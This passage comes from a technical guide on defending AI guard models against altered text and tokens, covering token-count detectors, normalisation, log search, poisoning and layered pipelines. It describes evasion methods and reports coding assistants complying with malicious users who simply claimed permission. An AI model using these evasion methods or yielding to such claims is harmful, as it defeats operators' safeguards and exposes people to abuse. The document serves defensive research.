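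*Modeling the Attack* compares the raw and cleaned texts instead of their scores. It counts the edits between them, measures how similar their meanings are, and gives both results to a detector of AI-written text as extra inputs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this detector caught 82.6% of texts altered at the sentence level, against 48.8% for one trained on altered examples in the usual way. The gain is surprising because cleaning characters can't reverse a paraphrase. The usual detector's training set included altered AI texts but no altered human ones. If the new detector's training set had the same gap, it may have learned to treat any difference between the raw and cleaned texts as a sign of AI, much as a guard model can learn to treat every misspelling as harmful.

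The signal also misses any alteration that the normaliser has no rule for, because $\Delta$ is then zero.

### Ordinary text that looks suspicious

The thresholds in *Broken-Token* come from English prompts. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives characters per token for ordinary web text in three other languages. Its GPT-OSS column is comparable with the GPT-4o threshold because the two share a tokenizer, according to Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*

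| Text | Qwen 3 | Llama 3 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.45 | 1.29 | 1.47 |
| Japanese | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| Korean | 1.47 | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| *Broken-Token* threshold | 2.69 | 2.71 | 2.92 |

These averages are so low that the detector would flag almost every normal message in the three languages. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that a Chinese character conveys more than a Latin letter, so a token of one or two characters can be a complete word rather than a fragment. Zychlinski and Kainan found that their method also failed to separate Arabic from encoded English.

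In other languages, the result depends on the tokenizer. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) compares token counts on 25 languages of India. At the median, Gemma 3 uses 0.90 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, and Llama 3 uses 1.62 times as many. A message with 3.0 characters per token under GPT-4o's tokenizer would have about 3.3 under Gemma's and 1.9 under Llama's, so only the Llama detector would flag it. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) finds that OpenAI's latest tokenizer narrows the gap between languages, so an operator has to choose the threshold again after changing tokenizers.

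English speakers can trigger false alarms too. *TokAlign++* (2026) reports that Python code averages about four bytes per token with the Llama 3 and Qwen 2 tokenizers, while VHDL, a circuit design language, averages 2.48 and 2.30. (In plain English and code, byte and character counts are nearly the same.) Mathematical papers average 2.78 and 2.74, just above the thresholds, so many individual passages must fall below them. A chemical formula such as C₈H₁₀N₄O₂, typed with ordinary digits, takes almost as many tokens as characters.

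Unfamiliar names also tend to have few characters per token. Roberts and colleagues ran the Hawaiian name of the reef triggerfish, humuhumunukunukuāpuaʻa, through a range of tokenizers, which split its 22 characters into 9 to 13 tokens, or at most 2.4 characters per token. The longer word "antidisestablishmentarianism" always had at least 3.1. A short message that is mostly a person's name or a place name could easily fall below the threshold.

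Averages over a large collection of text hide these short messages. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) recommends comparing tokenizers by dividing total length by total tokens, because averaging the ratios of separate texts gives short ones too much influence, but a detector has to handle those short texts too. For example, a message of 400 characters and 100 tokens and another of 8 characters and 4 tokens together average 3.9 characters per token, but the second has only 2.0 and gets flagged. An operator therefore needs the ratio for each message in a sample of harmless traffic, particularly the lowest few percent.

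### A second tokenizer or separate thresholds

Zychlinski and Kainan propose using GPT-2's older tokenizer to identify scripts on which the usual threshold fails. This tokenizer works on bytes and has few tokens for non-Latin scripts. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) measures only 1.7 bytes per token for Hindi, where each letter takes three bytes, so many tokens contain just part of a letter. When a program decodes such a part on its own, it prints at least one placeholder symbol. The program can therefore add up the lengths of the separately decoded tokens and divide by the length of the text:

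$$r(x) = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{len}(\mathrm{decode}(t_i))}{\mathrm{len}(x)}.$$

For plain English, $r = 1$. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six GPT-2 tokens. Each token decodes to at least one character, so $r$ is at least 2. The detector applies the usual threshold only when $r$ is 1.

This rule prevents many false alarms on Chinese and Arabic by leaving text in those scripts unchecked. Zychlinski and Kainan set aside altered Chinese and Arabic because they found no firm evidence that such attacks succeed, which is a weak reason to exempt so many users' messages. The rule also needs a margin, since a single emoji in an English message can raise $r$ slightly above 1. It doesn't prevent false alarms on code, formulas, or languages in the Latin alphabet that the tokenizer splits into shorter tokens than English. French averages 3.34 bytes per token with Qwen 3, compared with 4.64 for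 English, so ordinary French text is much closer to the threshold.

Another option is to set a separate threshold for each language and type of text, so that it flags, say, 1% of harmless messages in each. But the application has to identify the language first, which is hard when a message is short or someone has altered it.

Counting bytes instead of characters would also help. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Chinese, Japanese and Korean text averages between 4.4 and 5.0 bytes per token with a recent Qwen tokenizer, about the same as English. But counting bytes would make the detector weaker against look-alike letters. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, so if a word split into single Cyrillic letters, each token would have a length of two instead of one.

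### Blocking, escalating or recording

Blocking every flagged request stops some attacks immediately, but it also refuses every harmless request flagged by mistake. Jain and colleagues call it "untenable" to drop one in ten harmless requests, which is roughly the rate of their windowed filter. A characters-per-token threshold set for English would also block so many Chinese requests that Chinese speakers could hardly use the service. Blocking makes sense only where unusual text has no legitimate purpose, such as a form that accepts a short comment in one known language, and even there names and typing errors will cause false alarms.

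Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences. This is usually the better choice because a larger guard can reconsider the messages and let harmless ones through. In a service that runs a small guard first, an unusual token count can also send an altered message to the larger guard when the small one has scored it as harmless. This adds little delay on average if flags are rare. Llama Guard 4 took 718 milliseconds per request in tests by Jeon and colleagues, so escalating 2% of traffic would add about 14 milliseconds to the average request, though users whose messages were flagged would wait the full time. The larger guard should receive both the raw and cleaned versions, since alterations raise the miss rates of large guards too.

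Recording a flag without acting on it won't stop an attack, but false positives won't harm users either. This suits signals whose false-positive rate is unknown, which currently include sliding windows and score disagreement. After a few weeks, the operator can count the flags by language and type of text, read a sample, and decide which signals are reliable enough to trigger a second check. Because attacks are rare, most of the sample will be harmless even if the detector is good. Alon and Kamfonas warn that frequent false alarms lead people to stop paying attention.

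## Searching logs for manipulation, and what logs miss

An operator can also search a log of past requests for attacks. The Hacker News's report on HiddenLayer's TokenBreak attack includes advice to log misclassifications and look for patterns that hint at manipulation. This advice is hard to follow, because an operator can only log a misclassification after noticing it. Users may complain when their messages are wrongly blocked, but an attacker won't report an altered message that got past the guard. The log shows a low score and the decision "cleared" for that message, as it would for a harmless one.

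The operator therefore needs other ways to find the misses, such as looking for groups of similar requests with different scores, running a newer guard over old traffic, or asking people to read a random sample of cleared requests. All of these methods depend on what the log contains.

### What to record

| Item | What the operator loses without it |
|---|---|
| Raw bytes, as received | Invisible characters, look-alike letters and malformed characters |
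| Normalised text | A record of what the guard scored, and an easy way to match altered copies |
| Token IDs | Non-canonical tokenizations that someone submitted directly |
| Versions of the normaliser, tokenizer and guard | The ability to reproduce an old score |
| Score and threshold | Near misses, and gradual changes over several attempts |
| Decision, and the text that went to the target | Certainty about what the target received |
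| Later outcome | Evidence that a cleared request was harmful |

The later outcome might be a complaint from a recipient, a reply that the output guard blocked, or a reviewer's label. The log also needs timestamps and account identifiers so the operator can put related requests in order.

Suppose three people send the word "night". One types it normally, another inserts an invisible character, and the third has token-level access and submits it as two tokens, n | ight. If the log keeps only cleaned text, all three entries read "night". If it keeps the decoded text uncleaned, the invisible character is preserved, but the first and third entries can be told apart only by their token IDs.

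Token IDs can't replace the raw bytes either, because some tokenizers change the text before splitting it. Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer deletes spaces, so reviewers can't recover the original spacing from its tokens. The log viewer should also print the character code of each invisible character, because reviewers can't otherwise see it.

### Runs of similar requests

An attacker who has no copy of the guard must experiment on the live service, and the attempts usually resemble one another. Suppose the guard's blocking threshold is 0.8 and five successive versions of one message score 0.93, 0.88, 0.90, 0.71 and 0.46. The guard blocks the first three and clears the last two. A score of 0.46 is not suspicious by itself, but it is when it follows three blocked messages with nearly the same wording.

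To find such runs, a program needs a measure of similarity that tolerates small changes. One simple measure compares the sets $G(x)$ and $G(y)$ of three-character sequences in two texts:

$$J(x,y) = \frac{|G(x) \cap G(y)|}{|G(x) \cup G(y)|}.$$

"The pool is now open" contains 18 different sequences. With an extra "l" in "pool" it contains 19, of which 17 also occur in the original. The two versions have 20 different sequences between them, so $J = 17/20 = 0.85$. Two unrelated sentences of this length would normally score close to zero. Normalising the texts before comparing them makes many altered copies identical, but the raw texts are worth keeping because they show what the sender changed.

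Checking every pair among a million requests would take about 500 billion comparisons. A faster method stores a few hashes (short codes computed from pieces of the text) for each request and looks up earlier requests with the same hashes.

Researchers call this approach stateful detection because the detector remembers earlier requests. It began with image classifiers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) stored each account's recent images as compact vectors. If a new image's average distance to its nearest neighbours fell below a threshold, the system could cancel the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images. Because they assumed that each new account cost the attacker something, they counted how many accounts an attack would use.

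However, accounts can be cheap, so an attacker may use many. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses hashes to compare images across all accounts. It detected most of the attacks tested within two to six queries, although the attacks typically needed thousands to succeed. To limit storage, the paper proposes clearing the history every day or two, which in principle lets an attacker wait for the reset and then continue. *MalProtect* (2023), a similar defence for malware detectors, keeps a sliding window of recent queries, so its history is never cleared all at once.

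Later attacks overturned these results. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked four stateful defences and raised the attack success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. Their attacks used the defence's rejections to learn how different two queries had to be to avoid rejection. A log search has a small advantage because it doesn't have to react immediately, which gives the attacker less to learn from. Chen and colleagues had similarly suggested banning an attacker only after a random number of further queries.

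Harmless requests can also look alike, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out. Many people paste the same template into a chatbot, and an application may send the same form a thousand times with different names. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the order of the scores to separate similar but harmless queries from attacks. Frames from a security camera are similar, but the researchers expect their scores to vary independently. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous result, so the scores are related over time. Their detector found up to 100% of the attack sequences with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system. A 6% rate would still be far too high for a busy service, and the work still concerns images.

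### Stateful detection for language models

Two texts can mean the same thing without sharing many words, so detectors for language models usually compare the texts' embeddings. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a detector that works across accounts:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. A program computes the request's embedding and adds the request to the nearest group of earlier ones, or starts a new group.
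3. When a request looks suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough evidence from several sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together.

They tested it on cyberattacks split into harmless-looking tasks and spread over several accounts. With ten times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, the detector caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred times as much harmless traffic, the detector caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, each flagging about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Manipulated requests may well be rarer than one in a hundred, and the detector's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

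When six people attacked the detector for two months, it also caught ordinary attempts to get around the model's safeguards, because the attackers reused variants of the same text in new sessions and under new user names. But renaming files or changing the vocabulary could spread an attack across neighbouring groups and delay the review. Misspellings might do the same, since an embedding model also has a tokenizer. This is another reason to group requests by their normalised text.

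In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) put a detector based on Brown's design behind a guard and ran two automated attacks that search for a way past it. The detector reduced the attacks' success rates from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. They then adapted the attacks, either to keep related requests in separate groups or to mislead the model that reviews each group, and success rose to between 97% and 100%. When the attacker had to guess which embedding model the defender used, the first adaptation still succeeded at least 89% of the time.

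The detector also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the guard alone (0.35%). Once it had blocked a group, it refused every later request in that group, including harmless ones. An operator who uses groups only to select log entries for review avoids these extra refusals, but someone still has to read the entries.

Attackers can also evade detection by spreading a task over several accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against attackers who split a harmful task into individually acceptable requests and send them from accounts the service can't connect. Each defence was allowed to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated requests. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. At least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first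 attempt on types of task that the defences hadn't been developed on.

Altered copies of one harmful message are easier to connect because their texts are similar, even if they come from different accounts. The attackers in Sun and colleagues' study didn't need similar texts, and each of their requests was one an ordinary user might make. This result is a reason not to rely on account names to connect requests. Sun and colleagues suggest using better evidence of identity or making new accounts more expensive.

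### Most alerts are false

Suppose a million requests include 100 that someone has manipulated. A log search finds 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Requests | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, or about one in 102. If each flag takes 30 seconds to check, a reviewer needs 84 hours to find the 99 manipulated requests. Catching the one that was missed would barely change this workload. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the assumed rate.

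Precision, the share of flags that are right, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of manipulated requests, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. When $\pi$ is very small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless $f$ is also very small.

Tests on real traffic show how low precision can be even for content that is much more common. Górski and colleagues quote figures for several guards on Polish prompts from *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026). Wróbel and colleagues ran seven classifiers at their default thresholds on 3,000 random user prompts. Two people checked each prompt that any classifier flagged, and a third settled disagreements. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

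| Guard | Prompts flagged | Rightly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.1 | 85 | 66 | 77.65% |
| Bielik Guard 0.5B, version 1.1 | 89 | 67 | 75.28% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.0 | 110 | 74 | 67.27% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 31.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 13.62% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11.36% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 7.82% |

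The guards define harmful content differently, so the reviewers judged each one's flags by its own definitions. This makes the guards hard to compare, but more than nine in ten of Llama Guard 3 1B's flags were wrong even by its own definitions. Wróbel and colleagues developed Bielik Guard for Polish and for this kind of traffic, which probably helped it considerably.

Its 77.65% precision was possible because at least 2% of the prompts were harmful by its definitions. If only 100 requests in a million were manipulated, a detector with the same 0.63% false-positive rate would raise about 6,300 false alarms. Even if it caught all 100, only about one flag in 64 would be correct.

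An operator can make the work manageable by grouping similar flags, so that a reviewer judges each template only once, and by starting with the most suspicious groups. Some attacks in the lower-ranked groups will then go unread.

### Running a newer guard over old traffic

A newer guard may detect alterations that its predecessor missed. The operator can run it on stored requests and review those that the old guard cleared and the new one flags. The operator needs the raw text for this, because the new guard may use a different normaliser and tokenizer. At the latencies that Jeon and colleagues measured, rescanning a million requests one after another would take about an hour with their small encoder and about eight days with Llama Guard 4.

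The table of Polish guards gives an idea of what to expect, because versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the smaller Bielik Guard scored the same prompts. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the difference to a threshold problem in the crime category, which they fixed in version 1.1. False alarms fell from 36 to 19, but correct flags also fell from 74 to 66, so the newer version missed at least eight harmful prompts that the older one had caught. An operator who checks only the prompts that the new guard alone flags would overlook these, so it's worth also reviewing the prompts that only the old guard flags.

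A newer guard can also share its predecessor's weaknesses, especially if its developers started from the same model and kept the same tokenizer. If both guards miss an alteration, rescoring the logs won't reveal it. A second guard from another model family, or one that reads bytes, is more likely to catch the first guard's mistakes. The new guard's flags will also include many false alarms, because the old guard has already removed the most obvious harmful requests and few remain.

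Once a reviewer confirms that a guard missed an attack, the operator can search the whole log for the same alteration. A look-alike letter used in one attack may appear in dozens of other cleared messages. The search doesn't depend on any guard's score, and it can show how long an attack has been working.

### Reading random cleared requests

Neither grouping nor rescoring can show how many misses remain. Wróbel and colleagues couldn't report how much harmful content their guards missed, because they didn't have anyone check the prompts that every guard had cleared. To estimate the number of misses, reviewers have to read a random sample of cleared requests, including those that look ordinary.

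Suppose they read 3,000 and find nothing wrong. If a share $q$ of all cleared requests is harmful, the chance of drawing none in 3,000 is $(1-q)^{3000}$. The largest value of $q$ that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-q)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The result therefore allows up to about 0.1% of cleared requests to be harmful. A quick approximation is three divided by the sample size.

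If 0.1% of a million cleared requests are harmful, the guard has missed 1,000. The miss rate is the share of all harmful requests that the guard clears, so if it caught another 1,000 in the same period, its miss rate is 50%. A sample of cleared requests with no harmful ones in it could still be compatible with a miss rate that high.

The sample is too small to detect rare attacks reliably. If 100 manipulated requests are hidden in a million cleared ones, a sample of 3,000 contains 0.3 of them on average and has only a 26% chance of containing any. To have a 95% chance, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 requests, which would take 250 hours at 30 seconds each. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful message they read. If they recognise only 80%, the upper limit after 3,000 clean results rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%.

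Reviewers can find more misses by reading a larger share of suspicious requests than of others. They might read one in ten of the requests with unusual token counts and one in 1,000 of the rest. To estimate the total, the operator counts each miss from the first group as ten and each miss from the second as 1,000. A single miss in the second group therefore adds 1,000 to the estimate, which makes it less precise than it may look. Leaving out the second group would exclude altered messages with ordinary token counts from the estimate.

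### What attackers' own logs contain

Attackers also keep logs, often by accident. The threat-intelligence team Cisco Talos examined prompt logs that AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had left on malicious users' machines. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* dates the study to 4 August.

The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, users simply said they were allowed to do something, and the model complied. Some claimed to own the systems they were attacking or described the work as a security competition. Others split the work over several sessions, used neutral verbs or stored a general permission in the assistant's memory. One user gave up on a model that refused and moved to an uncensored one.

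A search for strange characters or a low number of characters per token would have found few of these users, and normalising their messages would have changed nothing. The study is a good reason not to spend an entire review budget on token statistics. Reviewers can also learn less from single requests when users split work over sessions, which is one argument for grouping requests.

But the sample covers only people who used coding tools and left their logs where Talos could find them, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. People who want to get spam or abuse past a filter have different goals and may rely much more on altered spelling. Talos also gives no overall rate for each technique. If claiming to have permission usually works, few people have a reason to try anything harder, so encoding might become more common where that claim stops working.

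### Rehearsal and delay

A log search can't find an attacker's failed attempts if they were made offline on an open-weight copy of the guard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit.

The attacker may still leave evidence later. A spammer has to send the finished message to many people, and someone who has found a useful alteration will probably use it on other messages. Rescoring can also catch a single request if the new guard handles the alteration better. A one-off message that every available guard misses will stay hidden unless a reviewer happens to sample it or someone reports it.

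Even a successful search usually comes too late to stop the first attack. If the operator rescores traffic weekly, a manipulated message can go unnoticed for up to seven days, and by then the target has answered it or a person has read it. The operator can still suspend an account, warn recipients, add a character to the normalisation table or save the message for retraining. Brown and colleagues avoid most of the delay by checking requests as they arrive, with little extra latency for about 99% of traffic. However, they count an attack as caught when the detector denies any of its harmful requests, so part of the attack may already have succeeded.

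### Privacy and retention

Logs of raw messages are the most useful but also the most intrusive, because they can contain names, medical questions, passwords and drafts of private letters. Chen and colleagues warn that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Their compact vectors reduce the amount stored, and the one-way hashes that Li and colleagues use make it hard to reconstruct the original image.

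Hashes protect short texts less well. Someone who suspects that a user sent a particular sentence can hash that sentence and look for a match. A keyed hash, which can't be computed without a secret key, prevents outsiders from doing this, but not anyone who has the key. Hashes also can't replace the text for rescoring or human review.

Laws, contracts or the operator's own policy may require deleting logged text after a certain time, which limits how much traffic a new guard can rescore. If an operator deletes raw text after 30 days and receives a new guard every 90 days, the new guard can score only the most recent third of the traffic since the last update. The operator can score requests with a second guard shortly before deleting them, but guards released after the deletion can't score them.

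The operator can delete most raw messages early and keep scores, versions and token counts for longer. These records show when a guard's scores started to drift, but not why. Where the rules allow it, the operator can also keep a small random sample of raw messages, such as 3,000 from a million requests, in a more restricted store for comparing future guards. Confirmed attacks need their own deletion rule, because copies often end up in test sets and training data, where an ordinary deletion program won't find them.

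### Poisoned logs

When operators retrain a guard on their logs, outsiders can contribute to its training data. An attacker could send many examples chosen to mislead the guard, which might teach it to clear a harmful pattern or flag a harmless one. The danger is greatest when operators use the old guard's verdicts as labels, because a successful evasion then enters the training set labeled "harmless".

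A modest number of examples may be enough. DARWIN-Guard improved substantially with only 500 disguised harmful prompts in its training data. Qi and colleagues chose those prompts carefully, so the result shows that a few hundred examples can matter, but not what 500 hostile ones would do.

The closest measurement comes from Sabolić and colleagues, who planted requests in a stateful detector's memory rather than in training data. They mixed harmful requests with ordinary questions on one topic, so that the detector blocked the whole topic. Planting 250 requests, 0.1% of all traffic, raised the false-positive rate by 5.2 percentage points. In about 250,000 requests, that means roughly 13,000 more harmless requests blocked, or about 50 for each planted one. Retraining works differently but carries a similar risk, since a guard that learns to associate an ordinary topic with harm will block other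 people who write about it.

Attackers can also manipulate a guard model through feedback buttons. Wróbel and colleagues let visitors to their public demonstration rate Bielik Guard's answers, and use the ratings to improve the data and the model. Their original training set had some protection, because each text received seven or eight ratings on average and the system assigned texts to volunteers at random. The training label was the share of volunteers who chose a category, so one dishonest rating out of eight would shift it by 12.5 percentage points. A group that could choose which texts to rate would have much more influence.

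Text in a log can also mislead a language model that reviews it. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, attackers put false classifier results and approvals into their messages to influence the reviewing model. The detector caught this in 528 of 644 sessions. The reviewing program should keep genuine scores in separate fields that users can't write to, and people should check some of its decisions.

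Before retraining, the operator can remove near-duplicates and limit how many examples come from one account or group of similar messages. If someone sends 500 versions of a message, the operator might keep five. An attacker with many accounts and varied wording can get around these limits, so people also need to check the labels, including a random sample of messages marked harmless. The test sets used to decide whether to release the new guard should come from a separate, trusted source. If they came from the same log, planted examples could make a damaged guard appear to have improved.

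## Combining the defences and testing them

No single defence handles both altered text and altered tokens, so operators usually run several in sequence. The order matters because some defences remove evidence that later ones use.

### Two requests, layer by layer

Suppose a toy guard must flag messages about revolutions and blocks any that score at least 0.8. One user asks, "How much C8H10N4O2 is in a cup of tea?", using the formula for caffeine. Another writes about a revolution but swaps two letters ("revolutoin") and replaces an "o" with its Cyrillic look-alike. The scores below are invented.

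The token check comes first because every later step needs the text. If a request arrives as token numbers, the application decodes them and encodes the text again. This is the only layer that repairs altered tokens. Both requests arrived as plain text, so the check changes nothing. The application repeats the check on the complete conversation, including its template, just before the target runs.

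Normalisation deals only with altered text. It restores the Cyrillic letter but does not correct the swapped letters. It should leave the formula unchanged, but a careless rule for symbols might turn the 4 into an "a", so the application keeps the raw version of each message.

The guard scores the raw and cleaned versions of each message and keeps the higher score. The tea question scores 0.02 either way. The other message scores 0.10 raw and 0.55 cleaned, which is still too low to block. A guard retrained on misspellings might have scored it above 0.8.

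The program also uses token statistics to detect altered text, and it can do this while the guard is running. It computes them from the raw tokens because cleaning can remove the fragments it is looking for. It flags both messages because each contains a run of very short tokens.

A larger guard then reviews the raw and cleaned forms of the two flagged messages. It clears the tea question and blocks the other, so the user who asked about tea gets an answer after a short delay. The log keeps the raw bytes, token IDs and scores for both messages, which can help with either problem later.

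### Where the layers fail together

If the second user had described the revolution in ordinary words without naming it, the token check, the normaliser and the token statistics would have found nothing unusual. The decision would have depended entirely on the two guards. If the guards have similar training data and the same tokenizer, they are likely to miss some of the same messages.

A look-alike letter missing from the normaliser's table defeats both the normaliser and the comparison of raw and cleaned scores, though token counts might still reveal it.

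Layered defences can also break one another. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents' memory, wrapped four of them around one data store. One defence could then no longer reach the store and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, but they note that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. In a guard pipeline, a similar fault might pass an empty string to the guard, which would score it as harmless.

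### How false positives add up

If any one of several filters can block a request, and their errors are independent, the share of harmless requests blocked is

$$f = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the false-positive rate of filter $i$. For filters at 2% and 1%, this gives $1 - 0.98 \times 0.99 = 2.98\%$. In a million harmless requests, one filter blocks 20,000 and the other blocks 9,800 of the remaining 980,000. The total would be 2% if the errors overlapped completely and 3% if they never did, so overlap makes little difference here.

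Sending flagged messages to a second guard wrongly blocks far fewer messages than blocking them all outright. Suppose the 2% filter blocks the messages it flags, but the 1% filter sends its flagged messages to a larger guard, which wrongly blocks one in twenty of them. The combined false-positive rate is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \times 0.05$, or about 2.05%.

Real pipelines can do much worse than the formula suggests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) combined seven safeguards around a chat model. They set each safeguard that had a threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. From the safeguards' separate results, they predicted that the full system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards change the prompt, so later ones receive text unlike the text in their separate tests.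 The thresholds also didn't keep the block rate at 1% on other collections of harmless text.

### Why multiplying miss rates is too optimistic

An attack gets through only if every layer misses it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for the combined miss rate, $\prod_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is the miss rate of layer $i$ and the layers are assumed to be independent. Under that assumption, two guards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. Guards tend to miss the same difficult messages, so the actual combined rate is usually higher.

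Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and two guards each miss 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each guard misses 80% of them. Each guard then misses 9.8% of attacks overall. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of just under 1%. But even if the guards' errors are independent within each group, both miss $0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.8^2$, or about 6.4%, of attacks. Heavily altered text is probably hard for most guards, so their combined miss rate can be higher than the product of their individual rates even if they share no code or training data.

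For two layers with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the exact combined rate is

$$m_{12} = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Multiplication is correct only when $\rho = 0$.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this for checks on AI agents' actions. The test used 560 actions that should have been blocked, a layer of 174 text-matching rules, and several language models acting as judges.

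| Pair | Missed alone | Predicted together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Almost five times as many actions got past both judges as would be expected from multiplying their individual miss rates, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The result for the rules and the judge was close to the expected figure, but only seven actions got past both, so their true combined miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%.

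This is a reason to add a layer that uses a different signal, such as token statistics, to a guard pipeline before adding another guard of the same kind. The extra layer still has to work on the traffic the pipeline receives. On 87 actions from a field its rules didn't cover, Yang's rule layer missed 52.9%. Adding rules for that field improved the rule layer's own results, but the new rules caught nothing that the judges had missed.

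Unlike Yang's test, Alotaibi and Ahmed's included an adaptive attacker. Two of their seven safeguards looked for unusual tokens. An attack that wrapped requests in fluent sentences succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, but neither token filter made a clear difference. When a language model attacked by rewriting its own prompts, the same guard let 19% through. Against attacks in ordinary language, the seven safeguards therefore gave much less protection than one would expect from seven.

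### Delay and other costs

Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* gives rough delays of under 5 milliseconds for pattern checks, 15 to 50 for a trained classifier and 25 to 150 for a small language model acting as a judge. Measured delays vary more widely, from 3.6 milliseconds for the encoder that Jeon and colleagues tested to 14.3 for the one-token Russian guard and 718 for Llama Guard 4.

Splunk recommends running the fastest checks first. This saves time as long as a fast check can block a request or pass it on for further checks, but letting a fast check give a request final approval is risky. In the example above, most of the extra delay would come from the larger guard. If that guard were Llama Guard 4, the tea question would be delayed by about 0.7 seconds.

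The delay also depends on where the guard runs. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that an input check can run alongside the target, whereas an output check may have to delay the reply. The benchmark sends one request at a time, so its results exclude queueing delays on a busy service.

| Defence | Retraining | Added delay | Harm to clean inputs | Language coverage | Main weakness |
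|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding tokens | No | One tokenizer pass | None for plain text; removes useful custom splits | All | No effect on altered text |
| Text normalisation | No | Usually under 5 ms | Can damage maths, code and names | Needs rules for each script | Alterations without a rule |
| Token translation | No | A second tokenizer pass | Not measured | Probably weaker outside English | 12.63% of attacks still worked |
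| Training on many segmentations | Yes | None | Lower benchmark scores in chat models | Uneven | Examples contain no misspellings |
| Retraining on altered text | Yes | None | Can flag harmless misspellings | Languages in the training data | New kinds of alteration |
| Characters per token | No | Almost none | Flags names, code and formulas | Needs separate thresholds | One altered word in a long text |
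| Larger second guard | No | 718 ms for Llama Guard 4 | Adds its own false positives | Depends on the guard | Shares misses with the first guard |
| Log search | No | None | Privacy risk | Depends on reviewers | Finds attacks late |

For a service that accepts plain text, normalisation and token counts are the easiest defences to add to an existing guard. A service that accepts token numbers should add re-encoding first.

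### Building test sets the guard hasn't seen

A test needs harmful and harmless messages, each in a clean and an altered version. Altered harmless messages matter as much here as in training. Some harmless messages should also contain words that are common in attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts of this kind, and Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three.

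The developers need to keep some kinds of alteration out of training, as for the release gate, and to split the original messages between training and testing before altering them. If they alter the messages first, a clean message may end up in training and its misspelled copy in the test, and the guard may recognise the message without having learned to handle the misspelling.

Test data can easily leak into training data, as it did with the Polish classifier Baszta. Górski and colleagues checked six public benchmarks against Baszta's training data, which contained 899 of the 900 texts in one benchmark, PL-Guard, and 765 of the 900 in its altered version. On PL-Guard, Baszta reached an F1 score of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text, wrongly flagged only 1% of safe text and performed just as well when the text was altered. Without the overlap check, these results would have suggested a nearly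 perfect guard. The researchers attributed them to memorisation and excluded them.

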